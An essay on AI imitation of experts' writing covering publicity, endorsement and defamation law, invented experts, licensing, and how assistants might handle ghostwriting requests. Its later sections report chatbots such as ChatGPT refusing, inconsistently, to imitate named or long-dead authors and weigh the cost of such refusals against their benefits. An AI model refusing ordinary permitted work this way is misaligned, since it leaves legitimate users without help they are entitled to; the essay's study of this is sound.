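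It's much less certain whether publicity law could protect an expert's writing style when the expert's name isn't used. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue over a car advertisement that used a sound-alike. An expert could make the same argument about prose, but hardly any expert is recognisable from a paragraph, whereas listeners recognised Midler within seconds. Musicians are now testing how far the idea extends. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports a proposed class action accusing the music generator Suno of exploiting musicians' "identifying attributes".

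A company facing such a claim would argue that federal copyright law deliberately leaves style free for anyone to use, and that states can't restrict it. That argument failed at an early stage in a 2023 case about a face-swapping app, according to Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext*. But a face is easier to separate from what copyright covers than a prose style is.

**False-endorsement law**, part of the federal Lanham Act, covers uses likely to make people think someone approved of a product or is connected to it. The developer's article is a good example if it helps sell houses. A clear label does matter here. The voice actors' Lanham Act claims failed. *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (Tushnet, 2025) lists publicity, consumer protection and contract among the claims that survived. Angwin sued in the same court eight months after the ruling, which may help explain her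 choice of claims.

**Defamation** requires a false statement about someone that damages their reputation. Putting Amsel's name on a sensible article she didn't write is probably not defamatory, even though the byline is false. She has a much better case if the article contains invented flood data, because readers may think she is incompetent or dishonest. The Supreme Court held in *Masson v. New Yorker* (1991) that an altered quotation can support a public figure's claim if it materially changes the meaning of their words.

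| | Developer's article under her name | Blogger's labelled imitation | Consultant's newsletter in her manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Only if it copies her wording | Only if it copies her wording | Only if it copies her wording |
| Right of publicity | Strong claim, because her name helps to sell houses | Weak for free commentary, stronger if the blogger sells it | Very weak, because nobody uses her name |
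| False endorsement | Strong claim | Weak if readers see the label | Very weak |
| Defamation | Depends on what the article makes her say | Unlikely if readers understand the label | None, unless readers take the text to be about her |

Britain has no general right of publicity, but people there can object when somebody falsely names them as the author of a work, even if the work does them no harm. That rule fits the developer's article exactly. The politician Alan Clark used it in 1998 against the *Evening Standard*, which had run a spoof diary under his name and photograph. The paper named the real writer, but the judge found that many readers would still think Clark had written it, so the blogger is safer putting a note at the top of the article than at the bottom.

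### Do digital-replica laws cover text?

Lawmakers have recently written rules for AI copies of people, mostly with singers and actors in mind. The NO FAKES Act, which US senators reintroduced in 2025, would forbid unauthorised digital replicas, which it defines as highly realistic copies of someone's voice or visual likeness. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 defines a voice as a sound. A synthetic video of Amsel reading "Why the Levee Is Enough" could fall under both, but the same words in print would not count as a replica under either. Tennessee also protects names, so she might have a claim there over the byline.

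Angwin thinks the proposed federal law is too narrow and wants a national right of publicity instead. That seems better for written work, because the serious harm comes from using the expert's name. A law that treated imitated prose style as a replica would need a test for when two styles are too close, and in earlier experiments the verification programs' results often differed from readers' judgments.

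### Experts who don't exist

Publicity law doesn't help when the expert is invented, because there is no real person to bring a claim. In April 2025 the trade magazine Press Gazette investigated Barbara Santini, a supposed Oxford-educated psychologist whom *Vogue* and several British newspapers had quoted. It found no good evidence that she was real. Her stated employer was an online sex-toy shop. Several publications removed her comments. A company can gain a lot from such an expert, because each quotation may bring a link that raises the company's website in search results. A chatbot can now supply the quotations within minutes of a journalist's request.

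Writers can also invent an expert without meaning to. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a summer supplement in which a freelancer had used AI to recommend books by real novelists. Many of the books didn't exist. An article on hammocks in the same supplement quoted a University of Colorado professor of leisure studies whom 404 Media couldn't trace. The novelists could deny having written the books, but nobody could issue a correction on the professor's behalf.

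In 2026, *Vanity Fair* deliberately simulated a real person in an article about Anthropic. The writer, Joe Hagan, described a meeting with the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including the shoes he wore. Hagan revealed only at the end that the meeting never took place. According to Columbia Journalism Review, he had given Claude several of Amodei's published interviews and essays and told it to simulate an interview with variations on real quotations. Anyone who stopped halfway, or saw a quotation on social media, would reasonably believe that Amodei had said those words.

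An editor can catch an invented expert by phoning the university where the person supposedly works, using a number from the university's own website. Asking for a quotation by email proves very little, because whoever invented the expert can answer the email.

### Is it wrong if it's legal?

Angwin worries that a user who gets a bad grade after taking "her" advice will think less of her. That could happen, but using an expert's name without consent can harm her even when the advice is good. Newton's own draft received comments in the name of Timnit Gebru, one of the most prominent critics of how companies develop AI. An AI company was using her name to make its product more credible, and even excellent comments would have implied that she was willing to take part.

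A false column misleads readers about what the named expert thinks, even if it flatters her. If the developer's article on the levee is persuasive, Amsel's neighbours may sell or keep their houses because of it. Amsel then has to spend time denying a view she never expressed, and some of the article's readers will never see the denial.

Writers also fear that imitations will replace them. Ryan connects Grammarly's behaviour to the jobs and income that writers are already losing. In the fine-tuning experiment, readers often preferred a cheap model's imitation to a trained writer's, which suggests the fear is realistic for novelists. The fear applies less directly to academics, who earn little from op-eds. But a consultant whose newsletter sounds like Amsel and draws on her published work could take clients who would otherwise have hired her.

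A long tradition of learning by imitation weighs against all this. Benjamin Franklin taught himself to write by making notes on essays in *The Spectator*, setting the notes aside for a few days, and then trying to rebuild the essays from them. Researchers used almost the same exercise to fine-tune GPT-4o on novelists. Franklin needed a great deal of practice and developed his own style, while a trained model can serve thousands of customers at once, so the economic effects are very different. Still, it's hard to write a rule against the consultant's newsletter that would not also threaten a graduate student who has absorbed her supervisor's way of arguing.

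A commenter on Language Log adds that nobody owns the rules in Strunk's handbook, so a company may sell software that applies them and mention Strunk when describing it. That seems right, and a tool that summarised Angwin's published advice on investigative writing could be just as legitimate. Grammarly went further by presenting new comments on a particular draft as hers.

Parody and criticism also need the person's real name. A satirist can't mock Amsel's columns without making it clear whose they are, and she would probably refuse permission. A critic might want a model to write the best case Amsel could make for the levee, to show what her columns leave out. Requiring consent for these uses would let experts veto unwelcome commentary. Readers aren't misled as long as they can see at once that Amsel didn't write the text.

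Private use is harder to object to. Newton concedes that any chatbot will edit a draft the way he would if asked, and that he isn't paid for that either. TechRadar's *The feature was not a good feature* tried this with Google's Gemini, which readily produced advice in the manner of Patel and King. Newton thinks Grammarly behaved worse because it chose the names itself and charged for the result. Someone who asks a chatbot what Amsel would say also knows that the answer comes from the chatbot. But if that person pasted the answer into an article as Amsel's opinion, it would be no better than the developer's column.

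### Licensed experts

Some companies ask for the expert's consent. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, spent 30 hours recording commentary on Thoreau's *Walden* for a company called Rebind. Readers can discuss the book with Rebind's software, and Kaag told Times Higher Education that it uses his contracted commentary verbatim. Readers can therefore trust that he said those words and meant them, though the software selects which passage to use for each question.

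A week after Grammarly withdrew its feature, the detector company GPTZero offered a one-time fee of $2,000 to Wes Fenlon, a PC Gamer editor who had been on Grammarly's list. Fenlon would define a few of his editing principles and review sample outputs until they sounded like him, and GPT-4.1 would generate the comments. He refused to value his career at "a few editing suggestions and $2,000". GPTZero's method would at least have drawn on how he edits, unlike Grammarly's. But approving samples is much weaker consent than approving each comment, because nobody can know what the model will generate for future drafts.

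Superhuman is planning a licensed service too. Mehrotra wants a platform like YouTube, where experts choose to take part, decide on a business model and get paid. Consent and payment would meet most of Angwin's legal objections. Users could still mistake a model's answer for the expert's, and an expert who gets a share of the revenue has a reason not to correct them.

Consent can also cover more than the person intended. The two voice actors in the Lovo case recorded their voices in 2019 and 2020 for clients they found on the freelance site Fiverr. They say the clients told them the recordings were for limited purposes such as research. The clients worked for Lovo, which later sold clones of the voices. The court let the actors' contract claims proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025).

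Suppose Amsel, a hydrologist, signs a licence in 2026 that lets a company answer questions about floods in her name, for any purpose and for ever. Three years later, new soil surveys persuade her that many levees are worth raising after all. The company keeps recommending buyouts in her name, and she has no right to stop it. She agreed to everything the company did, yet its customers are paying for an opinion she no longer holds. An expert can consent to the use of her past work, but she can't know in advance whether she will agree with answers given in her name years later.

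A fairer licence would therefore limit the subjects, require the company to show users the date of her last review, and expire unless she renewed it. It would also let her withdraw her name at any time, even if the company kept the software. California already refuses to enforce some digital replica contracts if they don't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union. Like the other replica laws, this one was written for performers' voices and likenesses, so it wouldn't help Amsel with text.

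### The dead

Vanessa Heggie, an academic at the University of Birmingham, called the use of David Abulafia's name "obscene", since he had died only weeks before. The New York statute that Angwin relies on protects only living people. Separate laws cover some of the dead, for 40 years in New York and 70 in California, but mainly those whose names had commercial value, so a medieval historian might not qualify. Britain's rule against false attribution lasts for 20 years after death, but it applies to works, and a one-line editing comment may not count as one.

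Heirs can give legal permission, and they may have good reasons to, such as keeping a scholar's work in use. They can rightly license his books, letters and recordings. But they usually don't know what he would have thought of an argument made after his death, and a model usually can't determine it either. Historians have long speculated about what Keynes would say about a modern recession, and readers know the speculation is the historian's. If a service presents such speculation as Keynes's own advice, nobody holds the view or can answer for it.

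A living expert can also disown an imitation. When Newton sent Kara Swisher a screenshot of her supposed advice, she quickly called the company's executives "rapacious information and identity thieves". Abulafia's colleagues had to object for him, and they knew to do so only because somebody happened to see his name.

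## What should an assistant do when asked to write in an expert's voice?

Grammarly chose its experts without asking them or the user. An ordinary chatbot receives a request from a user and can write the text, ask for more information or decline. Responses have varied a lot between companies' chatbots, and ChatGPT's have also varied from week to week.

### What chatbots do now

The research outlet No Latency tested how five chatbots handle literary imitation and published its results on 15 July 2026. According to *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (The Next Web, 2026), ChatGPT and Perplexity declined requests that named a living author and offered something else. Claude and Microsoft's Copilot wrote the imitation with caveats about originality, and Google's Gemini wrote it without any. ChatGPT still imitated dead authors then. Perplexity refused those requests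 too, according to *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (Keverenge, 2026). The audit covers only 35 responses, about seven per chatbot, so it's good evidence that the companies differ but not that any chatbot is consistent.

The Next Web reports that by 27 July, Ars Technica had found ChatGPT declining to imitate Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway as well as J.K. Rowling. When Moon asked for a mystery in Agatha Christie's style, ChatGPT replied that her works were still under copyright, then wrote something with the qualities she is known for. Moon therefore thought the refusal was more of a disclaimer. Hajdari's *Copyright win* recounts that Fast Company had a similar experience with John Steinbeck, when ChatGPT declined and then produced an unrequested 750-word story set in the Depression.

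The Next Web infers that OpenAI now protects every author whose work is still in copyright. That would explain ChatGPT's refusal to imitate Christie, but not its refusal to imitate Dickens, who died in 1870. Keverenge got it to imitate Shakespeare and Marlowe without trouble, so ChatGPT may just be inconsistent. The December version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had no such rule for text, and the company didn't answer Ars Technica's questions.

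The most likely reason for the change is that several authors are suing OpenAI over copyright. A refusal meant to reduce copyright risk may not protect readers from a false byline. These tests also used novelists and playwrights, so they don't show what happens when someone asks for a column by a working cardiologist.

There is less evidence about professionals, and it is older. beSpacific describes an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4 Turbo impersonate 112 people who had appeared on the BBC programme *Question Time*, including journalists and medical experts. Effortless Academic's *How I made ChatGPT write in the style of a famous scientist* presents a ChatGPT bot that imitates Nathan Swenson, an ecologist the newsletter's writer admires. The bot relies on a "style blueprint", a terse paragraph describing how Swenson writes. A filter that looks for famous names would probably miss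 both Swenson and the blueprint.

### The developers' rules

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Its honesty rules cover Claude's own sincere assertions. A column Claude drafts for someone else isn't such an assertion, so Claude doesn't lie by writing "I have treated heart patients for twenty years" for a cardiologist who has. Whether Claude should help depends on the harm the text could do.

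Some of the document's examples from editing and programming apply well to ghostwriting. If a user asks for help with the flow of an essay, Claude shouldn't substantively change its content. If it notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. And if it can't find a proper way to make a program pass its tests, it should tell the user instead of rigging the result. A ghostwriting assistant would likewise point out a doubtful figure instead of silently replacing it, and leave a gap where it has no reference.

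Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users from impersonating real people "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin", except in clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction. This plainly rules out a property developer's column published under a hydrologist's name. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

The rule on authorised ghostwriting is less clear. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited false attribution only "without consent or legal right", which protected a press officer who had the expert's permission. The current rule lacks those words. An expert who publishes a model's draft as her own isn't impersonating anybody, but a strict reader could argue that a press officer who writes as her with a model is, and that the audience is misled about where the text came from.

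Another clause in the current policy forbids users to "submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution". If permission alone is enough, Stanley Druckenmiller would not have needed a notice, because he had the *Wall Street Journal*'s permission. A contributor who secretly uses Claude for a *New York Times* essay has neither permission nor attribution. An expert who writes her own newsletter needs nobody's permission, but if the clause requires an attribution that readers can see, it forbids nearly all undisclosed AI ghostwriting. Anthropic probably had cheating students in mind, since the 2024 version of the clause mentioned "academic dishonesty" instead.

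Older versions of Anthropic's policy included two stricter rules that the company has since dropped. One barred users from impersonating a human by "presenting results as human-generated", which any AI-written column does if it has a person's byline and no notice that AI wrote it. ConductAtlas' *AI Impersonation Prohibition* shows that this rule was still in place in spring 2026. The other, in the 2024 policy, prohibited promoting a "particular political candidate, party, issue or position", which would rule out most op-eds if read literally.

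Two other parts of the current policy are more useful for expert opinion. They prohibit users from concealing who sponsors messages meant to influence public opinion, and from impersonating people to create a false impression of how widely a view is held. The first would prohibit the nuclear industry's ghostwritten columns, which a rule based only on the expert's consent would have allowed, since Sheldon Landsberger agreed to sign his.

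Other companies' rules are shorter. ConductAtlas quotes an OpenAI rule against impersonating "real people or organizations in misleading ways" and a Character.AI rule against using someone's name or persona without permission or outside "permissible contexts". OpenAI's rule covers only misleading impersonation, so it should allow a labelled pastiche. But since July, ChatGPT has been stricter than this rule about imitating famous novelists.

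### Five requests

Suppose a cardiologist uploads ten of her old columns and 600 words of dictated notes in which she argues that a new guideline would put too many people on statins. She asks for 800 words in her usual voice. The assistant should write the piece, because the claims and reasons are hers.

The assistant should take the expert's manner from her columns and her argument from her notes, since she may no longer believe everything she wrote in 2023. Where she mentions "that Danish trial" in her notes, the assistant should leave a visible gap in the draft for the reference. If she wrote in them that statins help "some" patients under 50, the column should keep the word "some". A story about a patient might improve the opening, and the assistant can ask whether she has one she is free to use. Below the draft, it should list anything it added, such as a sentence on side effects.

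The assistant doesn't need to make the user prove that she is the cardiologist. Anyone can copy ten published columns, but a person who also has 600 words of detailed reasoning about a guideline is probably the cardiologist or somebody who works with her. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review medical recommendations, but that rule covers advice to individuals and exempts general information.

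A university press officer asks an assistant to write a column on heat pumps in an engineering professor's voice, and says that she has approved it. She can't have approved a column that hasn't been written yet, so the assistant should ask what she agreed to. It may have been a topic, a conclusion or a full argument.

If the person asking has notes or a recording of the expert explaining her view, the assistant can write from those and return the draft with a list of claims for her to confirm. If he has only a topic, the assistant would do better to write six questions for a ten-minute phone call with her, since a human ghostwriter would also have needed to interview her.

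If he worked for a heat pump manufacturer, the column would have to state the connection, and the assistant should decline to help hide it. If he asked for four versions for four professors to sign, the assistant should decline even if all four were willing, because readers would mistake one argument for four independent ones.

A student might ask for 500 words on rent control in the style of a famous economist, for a seminar and labelled as an imitation. The assistant should just write it. It should put the label in the first line, where it is most likely to be kept when someone copies the text. It should base the piece on positions the economist has taken in print and not invent statistics, because someone in the seminar might believe them.

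Readers in the seminar can tell from the label that the economist didn't write the piece, but not whether the student did. The assistant can reasonably add a one-line reminder to check the course's rules. If ChatGPT treats economists as it treats novelists, it would refuse this request because it openly names a famous economist, even though it is the least harmful of the five.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a column on school vaccination, to be published under the name of an epidemiologist he has never met. He says she would agree with every word and that her papers prove it. The assistant should decline. Even if he is right about her views, readers would wrongly think that she had considered this particular case and would take responsibility for the column.

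The assistant can offer to write the same argument under the user's own name, citing the expert's papers, or to write a letter inviting her to write the column herself. It can also help him draft a column for her to consider, as long as the draft is plainly his, since she doesn't need an imitation of her voice to judge the argument.

Few people will describe such a plan so openly. If he instead pastes in her columns and claims to be her, the assistant may well believe him, and the remaining safeguard is an editor who phones her to check.

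For her fiftieth column, Ruth Amsel, the invented hydrologist, types "levees again, 800 words, like the last few". Consent isn't a problem, because she is using her own name and voice. But her readers will assume that she reasoned it through, and so far she has supplied only a topic.

Before drafting anything, the assistant should ask the columnist what the town should do, what convinced her, and what has changed since her last column. She could dictate the answers in three minutes. The assistant should also ask for some of her early columns as samples, because the last few are mostly a model's prose.

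Suppose the expert replies that she has no time and wants the draft anyway. I would have the assistant write it, since it's her column and she can still revise it to make it her own, but mark each reason the assistant supplied. It shouldn't invent anecdotes, such as a farmer phoning her at night.

An assistant can know that this is the fiftieth column only if it remembers earlier conversations. Otherwise, Amsel looks like a busy expert who needs help once. An assistant that remembers could mention once that she used to supply the argument and now supplies only the topic, since she may not have noticed.

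### What the precautions are worth

The best-supported approach is for the assistant to ask for the expert's claims before drafting, because the writers studied by Bhat and colleagues tended to judge suggestions instead of thinking up their own points. The assistant should also ask for reasons and exceptions, since bullet points alone did little to keep the text close to the writer's own in the study by Röttger and colleagues. It can skip any questions already answered in the notes it was given.

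Marking unsupported facts could have helped Jeff Hancock avoid invented references, and might have helped Amsel with her claim about building behind the levee. A model may not be able to verify that claim for her town, but it can easily check whether it was in her notes. The marks should appear beside the claims, since a general warning about AI didn't lead Röttger's writers to edit more. Nobody has tested whether specific marks work better. Marks probably stop working if there are too many, so common knowledge should go unmarked.

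An assistant should follow an almost absolute rule against inventing experiences or quotations for an expert, with an exception for labelled parody and fiction. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to fixed rules, but accept firm rules where errors are serious or where flexibility would invite manipulation. "Last week a patient told me" is a factual claim about the expert's life, and the assistant can't know it's true unless somebody has told it. The rule also restricts the assistant very little, because it can ask for a real case or present one openly as hypothetical.

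Mentioning the outlet's rule is useful because an expert may not know that the *New York Times* forbids even using AI to clean up a draft, and she could lose the column for doing so. The assistant's information may be out of date, so it should look up the rule or advise her to.

The choice is harder if she says she knows the rule and wants the draft anyway. The *Washington Post* asks guest writers to confirm that they used no AI, so the assistant would be helping her deceive a particular editor. I think it should decline to draft for that paper and offer to write the piece for a paper that allows AI use. She could still leave out the paper's name next time.

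### Judging a request without knowing who sent it

Anthropic's terms from July 2026 let it verify a user's identity in certain situations by asking for a government ID and a photo or video of the user's face, according to IT Question Answer's *Anthropic Updates Privacy Policy to Allow Identity Verification for Claude Users*. That could show that a user is Ruth Amsel, but not that a press officer speaks for a professor. It's also a lot to ask of someone who wants help with a newspaper column. In most cases the assistant has to go by the request itself.

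Suppose that 1,000 people paste in an expert's columns and ask for a new one, and that 2 percent of them are impostors. If the assistant refuses everybody, a quarter of the impostors give up and the rest use another tool. The refusal then prevents 5 false columns and turns away 980 legitimate users, or 196 for each false column prevented. More generally, let $p$ be the share of impostors, $s$ the share of them that a refusal stops, $H$ the harm of a false column and $C$ the cost of turning away a legitimate user. Refusing does more good than harm only if:

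$$p\,s\,H>(1-p)\,C$$

With these invented numbers, refusing is better only if a false column does more than 196 times as much harm as turning away one legitimate user. That seems unlikely for a column about heat pumps, but it could easily be true of a false column in an epidemiologist's name during an outbreak, especially since a legitimate user can also switch to another tool. The assistant should be more suspicious when a false column would be dangerous. When the stranger announces his plan, $p$ is close to 1, and refusing does almost no harm to honest users.

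Refusals are easy to get around, which matters because every workaround lowers $s$ in the formula. Hajdari notes that describing an author's style without naming them may still work. Anyone can also switch to Gemini or cheaply fine-tune a model on the author's work. But if the request is openly deceptive, the fact that another tool would produce the text is a poor reason to help, and some people will reconsider after a refusal.

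Refusing requests because they name a real expert can also keep experts from using AI to write in their own voices. A writer for Hackaday (2025), with thousands of articles on the site, tested whether ChatGPT could imitate that writer's own style and found that it could, "but not exactly". A filter that covered technology journalists would block that experiment. Not every writer welcomes such imitation. The political historian Laura Beers says it did not initially occur to her that Claude might be learning how she crafts her sentences. The Next Web reports that the Authors Guild urges writers not to use AI to mimic other people's distinctive styles. Both concerns are reasonable, but a filter on names would block writers along with their imitators. The user's plans for the text are a better basis for refusing, although the assistant often has to take the user's word for them.

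### When is advice paternalistic?

When a surgeon dictates a careful argument between operations and asks an assistant to write it up in her voice, the assistant should help without lecturing her that writing is good for the mind. She can decide for herself whether to risk getting worse at writing. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect people's decisions about their own lives, and to recognize that being unhelpful has real downsides and isn't a safe default.

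Unlike the surgeon, her readers haven't agreed to the ghostwriting. If the draft contains a reason she never gave, they'll think it came from a surgeon. Pointing this out to her protects them and gives her information she would probably want, so it isn't paternalistic. The same goes for a missing reference. Advice about her habits or her development as a writer can wait until she asks for it.

Even justified advice can become a nuisance when repeated. If every draft ends with the same paragraph about authenticity, the user will soon stop reading the end of drafts, where the assistant lists the claims she needs to check.

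### Harm from millions of acceptable requests

AI ghostwriting could reduce the variety of expert opinion even if every expert approves every column. The effect would build up across many columns, much as one household can water its garden from a river without noticeable harm, but ten thousand doing the same can dry it up.

In the earlier example of a hundred experts, with a correlation of 0.3 between model users' errors, readers lose nothing when the first expert uses the model. The second user reduces the hundred to the equivalent of 99.4 independent experts, and the seventeenth reduces it from about 58 to 55. The seventeenth expert may have sent the same request as the first, and the assistant can't tell from the request which one it is helping.

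The argument for weighing this harm is that one model can write columns for many experts, so any habit it has, such as repeatedly giving the same reason in columns on levees, can affect many columns at once. A hydrologist or editor who sees only one of them can't notice the pattern.

There are good arguments on the other side:

- Amsel asked for help with her column. If the common argument is also the best one, giving her a rarer one makes the column worse for the sake of people she has never met.
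- If the assistant steered her towards an unusual argument without telling her, it would be manipulating her.
- A company that adjusted thousands of experts' arguments to improve public debate would have a kind of influence that few people would want it to have.
- Nobody knows how large the harm is in newspapers, while the benefits of ghostwriting add up too, for example when researchers who struggle with English can join a debate.
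- Other models would write the columns that this one refused, often with the same reasons.

These objections seem to me decisive against refusing an expert or secretly changing her argument for the sake of variety, but much weaker against helping her in a different way. If the assistant asks Amsel for her own reasons before suggesting any, her column gets better and its errors become less like everybody else's. The assistant can also tell her that many writers on levees would use its first idea, and ask whether she has seen anything on her own river that counts against it. She can still choose the common argument.

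A coordinated campaign is easier to judge. A press officer who asks for the same argument in four professors' voices knows that readers will count it as four separate opinions, so the assistant can refuse without guessing what anyone else is doing.

Developers can do more about the rest than an assistant can in any one conversation. They could give a model notes from a hundred invented hydrologists, have it draft a column from each set, and check how often it adds reasons that weren't in the notes and which ones it repeats. If the same added reason appeared in forty columns, they could train the model to ask a question at that point instead of adding the reason.
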